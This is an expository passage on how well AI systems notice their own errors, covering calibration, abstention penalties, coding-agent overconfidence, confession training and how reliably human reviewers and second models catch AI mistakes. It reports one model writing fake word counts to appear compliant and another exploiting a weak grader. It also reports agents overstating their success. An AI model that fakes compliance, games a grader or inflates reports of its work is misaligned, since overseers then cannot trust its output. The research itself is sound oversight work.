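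Chow's rule also depends on good estimates of the chance of error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, and that they proposed separate thresholds for different classes of cases.

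### Deducting points for wrong answers

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gets its best expected score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

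p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) In Chow's terms, t is 1 − c.

A model that is told the penalty for wrong answers can guess less, as students do in an exam that deducts marks for mistakes. An employer can raise the penalty and check that the system abstains more often and that its remaining answers are more accurate. This tests whether the system acts on its doubts, which a confidence score alone can't show. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the method on four leading models from 2025. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had always abstained, unless an extra consistency check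 filtered their answers.

But giving every error the same penalty can favour the wrong system for a dangerous job. The table shows four ways the system in the running example might flag its work, counting flagged cases as abstentions. The last column multiplies the penalty for grave errors by 41, the weight at which the person and the system do equal harm if we leave detection out of the calculation.

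| What the system flags | False alarms | Grave errors left | Score if every error loses 9 | Score if grave errors lose 369 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 7,000 | 3,400 |
| 240 errors, 1 of them grave | 970 | 9 | 8,190 | 4,950 |
| 8 errors, all grave | 97 | 2 | 6,975 | 6,255 |
| Everything | 9,700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every error carries the same penalty, a system that flags 8 grave errors scores worse than one that flags nothing, because it saves 72 points in penalties but gives up 97 correct answers. With the larger penalty for grave errors, the system that flags them scores highest.

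### Setting the threshold by severity

A penalty of 369 points corresponds to t = 369/370, or about 99.7%. Applying that threshold to every invoice would stop much of the work, so an employer could set t at 50% for a small payment to a known supplier and 99.7% for a large one to a new bank account. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. But an employer testing a system for one job can grade the possible errors in advance.

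Separate thresholds for each kind of case are still a simplification, because the same case can produce either a minor error or a grave one. Kalai and colleagues point out that getting a lift's capacity wrong matters more than inventing the meaning of an acronym. But overstating the capacity is much more dangerous than understating it. It would be better to base the threshold on the chance of a grave error than on the chance of any error. If an escalation is as bad as one minor error and a grave error is 41 times as bad, the system should escalate once the chance of a grave error exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4%. That is 24 times the system's average rate, so it would have to pick out cases much riskier than usual.

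Very high confidence thresholds are also hard to check. By the rule of three, if a system gives answers with 99.7% confidence, it takes about 1,000 of them without an error to show that such answers are wrong less than 0.3% of the time.

### Systems that flag everything

Heavy penalties for missing grave errors can teach a system to flag nearly all its work. In Cacioli's tests, DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it had answered every question correctly in four of the five sets. Such a system would have a high false-alarm rate, so the employer should set a maximum rate before the test and compare only the systems that stay within it.

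It also helps to compare a system's flags with random ones. Choosing 1,210 of the 10,000 cases at random would catch 1.2 of the 10 grave errors on average, slightly more than the system that flagged 240 errors but only 1 grave one. A simple rule, such as holding every invoice with new bank details, is harder to beat. If the rule catches as many grave errors as the system's flags do, with the same number of false alarms, the employer can use it with any system, including one that never notices its own errors.

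## What experiments show about models noticing their own errors

The AI system in the running example must notice 8 of its 10 grave errors to let through as few as the person does. In experiments covering errors of any kind, models notice them anywhere from almost never to nearly always. Much of the difference comes from the task. Models have become far better at declining factual questions they can't answer, but coding agents from around the end of 2025 could hardly tell their failures from their successes.

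### Coding agents that expect to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models from around the end of 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Tasks in this benchmark are changes to real software that involve about four files on average. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after the change was finished. This agent could read the files but couldn't run any code.

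| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models expected far more successes than they achieved. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. Estimates made after reviewing the finished change were no more informative than those made beforehand, and possibly less so, though 100 tasks are too few to establish a difference. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the work depended on the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser.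 The estimate rose to 82% after a review of the finished change, but the change failed.

Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped more. After an ordinary review, they gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of being right, compared with 45% after a search for bugs. An employer who accepted every change rated 70% or higher would therefore have caught 28% of the failures with the ordinary review and 55% with the search. That is a large gain for a little over twice the cost, but 55% is still well short of 8 in 10.

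GPT-5.2-Codex's gain came only from a general loss of confidence. Its estimates fell by 11 points on good work and 12 points on bad work, and applying a standard statistical correction to its ordinary estimates gave much better calibration. The other two models lost more confidence in their failures than in their successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). If a larger test confirmed this, it would be a real improvement in telling successes from failures. Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

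Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while its true success rate was 27%. But its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved than on the ones it failed, so escalating a task whenever the estimate dropped would have interrupted many tasks it went on to solve. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models instead became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, apart from a trend among Anthropic's Claude models. This fits the lack of progress that the Princeton team found on GAIA.

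Barkan and colleagues also studied which tasks the models accepted when failure was costly. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so the harm came from overestimating. When the prompt included examples of a model's earlier failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others didn't change. An employer could try adding a system's own past failures to its prompt.

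More capable models can be much better at recognising good work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, on command-line tasks. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. Each model then picked the most promising of 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had made at each task. On the easier of two benchmarks, picking at random would succeed 42% of the time, and always picking the best attempt would succeed 85% of the time. The small models' picks succeeded 54% and 55% of the time, and GLM-5.2's succeeded 65% of the time. On one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one had worked.

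The models read records that included error messages and test results, which should make failures easier to recognise than from the answer alone. Picking the best of 32 attempts also requires only ranking them, whereas an employer usually has one piece of work and needs to know whether it is good enough to use.

### Errors in a model's own text

Kaddour and colleagues found mixed evidence that reviewing one's own work is harder than reviewing somebody else's. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own.

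Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a more controlled test. A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it. To separate the two, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, let the model continue, and compared how often it reached the right result:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

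A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of the identical errors in its own text would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, and the problems included trivial sums that any of them could do. The 14 did not include any of the newer models that reason at length before answering. Among Anthropic's models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

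Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui attributes the problem to the example conversations models are trained on, because people rarely write down a mistake and then correct it. In most of the conversational datasets Tsui checked, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. The weakness is therefore probably smaller in current reasoning models, which produce such words without being asked.

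The repair looks less impressive for errors that a model makes by itself. Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors as if somebody else had made them, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case no prompt would help. The result for "Wait" also covers only answers that contain an error, so it doesn't show how many right answers the word would make wrong.

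*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) measured that drawback with a different kind of prompt. Four small open-weight models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) solved maths problems step by step. After each step, they stated how confident they were that all their work so far was right. Theron kept only problems that a model solved some of the time, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each faulty solution. A check by hand agreed with Claude in 28 of 30 cases.

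The sample contained 2,017 solutions with an error. Average confidence at the first wrong step ranged from 95.1% to 99.9% across models. Llama's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other three models' confidence fell that much at fewer than 2% of their errors.

The models did respond to doubt when Theron supplied it. When the stated confidence after a wrong step was 10% instead of 95%, the share of errors they went on to repair rose by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. But the same doubt after a correct step reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Suppose doubt repaired 20% of a system's wrong answers and spoiled 20% of its right ones. Applied to all 10,000 cases in the running example, it would fix 60 errors and create 1,940 new ones. It would do more good than harm only if more than half of the doubted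 answers were wrong, so a system first needs a way to find its likely errors.

All four of Theron's models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and none was trained to backtrack. The results are a reason to be cautious about asking a simple model for running confidence scores, but they are weak evidence about the best current models.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain information about an error that never appears in its answer. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2025, on 7,227 trivia questions. It answered 75.5% correctly. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. Gemma labeled 98% of its right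 answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct. It noticed about a third of its errors with few false alarms, and when it rejected an answer, the answer was wrong about 84% of the time. A second attempt at the questions raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

The probe used the model's activity immediately after the answer, before the request to check it. It was better than the model's stated confidence or any other outward sign at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would later reject. It therefore adds little for the 68% of errors that Gemma approved. The probe also weakly predicted which revised answers would be right (AUROC 0.61), while the outward signs did not. The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B.

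In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters arithmetic problems containing planted errors in intermediate results, including values ten times too large or in the wrong unit. A probe separated corrupted calculations from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but was barely better than chance at predicting which corrupted calculations would end in a wrong answer. The models mostly stated either very high or very low confidence, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases.

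Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. When it flagged a possible error, they told the model to recheck its work or had it redo the previous step, but this spoiled about as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones. A more careful method generated several continuations and kept the one with the least error-like internal activity. With Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four answers and spoiled none. That's a tiny sample, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

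The philosopher Eno Agolli distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide whether to keep a conclusion, and the information available to its self-assessment. In Agolli (2026), *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, an agent correctly finds a security hole in some software. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns that investigations of this kind usually go wrong, but doesn't identify a mistake. If the agent automatically withdrew its finding, the hole would stay open. A self-assessment can be reliable overall but unreliable in the cases where it overrules the agent, because those cases aren't a random sample. Agolli would let the doubt delay action or prompt another check, but not remove the conclusion. For an employer, that means holding a doubtful payment and investigating it rather than cancelling it automatically.

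Agolli thinks that training a system to make its conclusions and self-assessments always agree wouldn't solve the problem. The system could learn to reason better, but it could also learn to approve whatever it had concluded.

### Training models to report their faults

Developers can also reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking, a model from August 2025. After the model answers, the developer asks it to write a separate report that lists its instructions, with whether the answer followed each one and any doubts. During training, a second model scores the report for honesty alone. The report doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words.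 The model wrote word counts after its sentences to make it look as though it had complied, then admitted in its report that it hadn't.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have left 8.8% of its faults unreported, still well below 2 in 10.

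OpenAI also deliberately trained the model with a weak grader that it could learn to fool. The model's answers got worse as it exploited the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty.

However, OpenAI found that nearly all the unreported faults occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it made a mistake. Confession training therefore works best on faults the model can recognise but might otherwise hide. It does less for misjudgements the model doesn't recognise, the kind of error that the nuclear power crews in Woods' study also missed. The confession also comes after the answer, so an employer would have to delay any irreversible action until it had read the confession. OpenAI did the training on a small scale and calls the work a proof of concept.

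### Declining to answer factual questions

Models have improved most clearly at admitting when they don't know a fact. The original version of *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory and are instructed that declining is better than being wrong. A separate model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

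The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't correct, so a model can have a low rate and know very little. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. The table also gives the share of all questions each model answered wrongly, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Version of the questions | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
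|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | Original | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Original | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | v1.1 | at most 48% | 4% | 2% to 4% |

GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon does not have one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 46, so its net score is at most 46.

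The questions changed in October 2026, so comparisons between the two versions are rough. Artificial Analysis notes that dropping the easy questions lowered most models' net scores, but it should have had little effect on the hallucination rate, which ignores right answers. The lowest hallucination rate on an earlier 2026 leaderboard, which used the original questions, was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. Models score almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones, which suggests that memorising the published answers doesn't explain the gains.

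Gemini 4 Argon declined or partly answered 96% of the questions it didn't get right. That rate would be more than enough for the system in the running example if it held for grave errors. But the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because nobody sees the answers a model withholds. Argon gets fewer questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, which may be because it knows less or because it declines questions it would have answered correctly. An employer would have to make Argon answer every question to find out.

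People aren't necessarily better than models at noticing their own errors. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on factual questions whose answers nobody could look up. Gemini and Claude were better calibrated than the people, but ChatGPT was not. Individual people were better than every model except Gemini at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but both people and models were close to chance.

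### Medical questions

In 2025 Griot and colleagues concluded that language models lack the self-knowledge needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) contrasts this with studies in which models could distinguish problems they were able to solve from those they might get wrong. It attributes part of the disagreement to differences in how researchers measure confidence.

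*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalysed MetaMedQA, the test behind Griot's conclusion, with two OpenAI models. Some of the test's 1,373 questions lack a correct option, and others have no answer that anyone could know.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
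| Missing correct options recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better on every measure, so it is no longer true that models in general lack self-knowledge. But it still overlooked about a third of the missing options, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. The comparison with GPT-4.1-nano also exaggerates a year's progress, because GPT-4.1-nano was the smallest model of its generation.

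The improvement may not extend to every medical task. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested several GPT models on telling probable Alzheimer's disease from cognitive problems caused by depression. The newer or supposedly stronger models weren't always better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The comparison was exploratory and covered a single diagnostic choice, but it's a reason to test a model on the work it will do.

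How well models' confidence matches their accuracy also varies between specialties. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. GPT-5 was the most accurate (91.1%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated (average calibration error 0.060). Gemini 2.5 was second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Averaged across the models, the calibration error was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so one overall figure could hide a specialty where confidence is much less reliable.

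A model can have a calibration error of 0.10 without ever being confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues interpret that error as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. Their interpretation fits a model that is 100% confident and right 90% of the time, but a model that is 60% confident and right 70% of the time has the same error and is never confidently wrong.

Two models can also have similar Brier scores and very different calibration. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models on diagnosing blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.11 for their leading diagnosis, but Claude's calibration error was 0.25 and Gemini's was 0.08. Gemini never expressed low confidence in its 200 answers, while Claude did so 18 times.

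### How little this shows about grave errors

These studies measure how well models notice errors in general, and hardly any separate dangerous errors from minor ones. The coding tests count a missing field on a web page as one failure, and they would count a change that deleted a customer's records the same way. *AA-Omniscience* counts a wrong drug fact the same as a wrong date.

The closest evidence comes from a medical task in which some errors can kill. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini could recognise a heart attack caused by a blocked artery from electrical recordings of the heart. ChatGPT's average confidence was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. Gemini's was 93.9% and 92.7%. Gemini's Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by reporting 50% every time. These averages combine missed heart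 attacks with false diagnoses of one, which are usually less dangerous. But a clinic that used a confidence threshold to decide which recordings a doctor should check would probably miss many heart attacks or send most of the recordings to a doctor.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on questions about patients' scans. Some of their answers left out new blood clots in the veins. The models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.124 at most), and Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence score of 10. Because the correlation covers all the answers, it doesn't show whether the models were less confident in the ones that left out clots.

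Grave errors may be easier or harder to notice than other errors. A tenfold overdose may look odd on rereading, while a wrong diagnosis that fits most symptoms will not. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was more confident about the wrong answers it approved than about the ones it rejected. If most grave errors in a job are similarly convincing, a system will catch a smaller share of them than of its errors in general.

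In the running example, the system would miss about 7 of its 10 grave errors if it noticed them as often as Gemma rejected its wrong answers. It would miss 4 or 5 at the 55% rate of the coding agents that searched for bugs, and fewer than 1 if it noticed them as often as Gemini 4 Argon avoided wrong answers to factual questions. The person misses 2, so an employer who used a rate from the wrong task could easily choose the wrong candidate.

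## Whether people or a second model catch what the system misses

A common reply to doubts about self-detection is that somebody will check the system's work anyway. If the system notices a share s of its G grave errors in time and a reviewer catches a share r of the rest, the number that do harm is

U = G × (1 − s) × (1 − r).

If a system makes 10 grave errors and notices none, its reviewer has to catch 8 to bring the total down to the person's 2. If the system notices 6, the reviewer has to catch only 2 of the remaining 4. A good reviewer can therefore make up for poor self-detection. But an employer has to measure r as carefully as s, and experiments suggest that r is often low.

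### Clinicians who get wrong advice

Automation bias affects even people who have learned to expect AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations.

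The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three altered ones was probably about twice as large. However, the trial had no group working without AI, and part of the gap may come from good advice that the first group didn't receive. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, had a baseline without AI, and wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below it.

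Experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explaining the AI's advice may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

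Between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong in the Pakistani and mammogram experiments, far more than an employer would accept from a real system. A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had a more realistic error rate. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of the 120. The pathologist had also been wrong without AI in 81 of those 93, and had gone from right to wrong in only 12. Automation bias therefore explains a small share of the missed errors in this trial, and most got through because the pathologists found the same cases hard.

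In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. Cardiologists overseeing the system identified most of them, and the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild, so this is weak evidence about whether reviewers catch grave errors.

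### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people become much more willing to decide that nothing is there, while their ability to tell a target from its surroundings hardly changes. Radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average effect may be overestimated, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. The effect was also larger when participants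 learned after every image whether they had been right, which few reviewers do at work. In two tasks modelled on real work, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback.

Most of these studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, but the system in the running example makes a grave error in 0.1% of cases. The closest evidence comes from a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

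If those rates applied to people reviewing an AI system's work, and the system made 100 grave errors of one kind in 10,000 cases, the reviewer would miss 8. If a better system made only 10, the reviewer would miss about 7, so the tenfold improvement would prevent almost no harm. Wolfe's figures are less discouraging, because the number of misses still fell about twelvefold when targets became 50 times rarer. With a more accurate system, fewer grave errors will probably get past the reviewer, but that reduction could be much smaller than the reduction in the system's own errors.

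The experiments tested people looking for rare objects in images, so applying the results to somebody who reads an AI system's letters or invoices is an inference. It is also an inference that a better system's remaining errors will be harder to recognise as well as rarer. The lung trial supports this second inference, because the pathologists working alone also got most of the AI's wrong cases wrong.

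### The time that checking takes

A reviewer who checked 40 cases a day would meet one of the system's grave errors about once every 25 working days. On the other days, nearly all the checks would confirm that the work was fine. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the time and effort that checking takes the verification burden. Feigh's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something, but not when they have finished checking it, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find one, somebody has to correct it and check the work again.

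Many people don't check AI output. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports a global survey in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Lawyers have filed documents citing cases that an AI system invented, though looking up a case is easy. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026) warns that overloaded experts may resign and that the junior colleagues who replace them may sign off on work faster.

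There is less evidence on how much time checking takes. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and it measured the whole task, so it can't show how much of the delay came from checking. Feigh doesn't claim that checking takes the same time in every job, and an employer can time its own reviewers. If checking a case takes half as long as doing it, reviewing every case uses up half of the labour the system was supposed to save.

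### Experts looking for planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts catch an AI's errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these planted errors, all of which a viewer could check against the video. The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

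The experts caught the planted errors 44% of the time and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which were the largest.

The experts changed their own scores 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% of the time after a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert whose own score was right should keep it when the AI is wrong, so a low revision rate isn't necessarily a failure. Noticing an error and doing nothing would be much worse in a job where the AI's version is used unless somebody changes it.

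A reviewer with these rates would catch 4 or 5 of the system's 10 grave errors and question 970 of its 9,700 correct cases. That may be optimistic, because the experts had judged every video before seeing the AI's score, and the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores, so errors were common. On the other hand, a wrong rating may be harder to recognise than a payment to the wrong account.

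### When a second model helps

A second model can check every case without getting bored, and it may catch errors that human reviewers don't know enough to spot. In one of Dong and colleagues' videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, but the AI flagged the error.

How much a second model catches depends on whether it makes different errors from the first. Suppose that two systems each get 300 of 10,000 cases wrong and give the same wrong answer in 150 of them. They disagree in 300 other cases, and each system is wrong in half of those. A person who settled every disagreement correctly would fix half of the first system's errors, including 5 of its 10 grave ones if the systems share grave errors at the same rate as other errors. Disagreements would reveal almost all of the first system's errors if the two systems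 erred independently, but none if their errors were identical.

The overlap in errors can vary within a single job, so an employer should measure it for each kind of work. Dong and colleagues ran their system on a Gemini model and on a GPT model. The Gemini version scored the visual qualities 0.67 points too high on average and the GPT version only 0.06, though the GPT version's average is small partly because its high and low errors offset each other. Comparing the two could reveal some of the scores that Gemini set too high. But both scored the videos' factual accuracy too high, by 0.83 and 0.66 points, so neither would be a good check on the other there.

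A second copy of the same model repeats the first one's consistent mistakes, which may be why the models Wu and colleagues tested improved their own advice less than they improved another model's. Dividing the work among several copies doesn't necessarily help either. When Dong and colleagues split the scoring among three agents running on one Gemini model, the average error was 0.55 points, the same as when they asked the model once. However, the three agents used more of the scale and left a clearer record of their reasons, which might make the scores easier for a person to review.

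### Choosing what people read and keeping them alert

An employer can increase the share of errors among the cases a reviewer sees by choosing which cases to send. The table applies several ways of choosing to the system in the running example. The two sets of flags come from systems that make the same 10 grave errors but differ in how well they detect their own errors. The last row uses the two systems that share half their errors.

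| What the person reads | Cases | The system's grave errors among them | Grave errors nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Flags on 240 errors, 1 of them grave, and 970 correct cases | 1,210 | 1 | 9 |
| Flags on 8 errors, all grave, and 97 correct cases | 105 | 8 | 2 |
| Cases where two systems disagree | 300 | 5 | 5 |

With good flags, about one in every 13 cases the reviewer reads contains a grave error, instead of one in 1,000. With poor flags, grave errors stay as rare as before, so it helps to read some unflagged cases too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on food-aid payments in the US. When people reviewed only what an AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their target for errors, even if the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect. When ordinary review covered other cases too, 25 met the target, even if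 the AI found only 60% of those errors. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show why improving the detector may help less than reviewing some of the cases it passes.

Flags can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with breathing failure. Their treatment accuracy was 50% with inaccurate AI advice and 55% when the AI abstained on some cases, slightly below their accuracy without AI. But when the AI abstained, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, particularly if they had little experience with AI. They may have assumed an abstention meant nothing was wrong, so a flag should probably include what the system is unsure about.

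Planting test cases is another way to keep reviewers alert. Airport scanners in many countries insert images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known targets into a search for rare letters. In one experiment, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% with no significant rise in false alarms. In another, it did not improve detection of a target that was never planted. Planting invoices with altered bank details might therefore help reviewers catch that fraud but not a duplicate payment. Raising the share of cases with a grave error from 0.1% to 10% would also take about 1,100 planted cases for every 10,000 real ones. Planting fewer would still let the employer estimate r.

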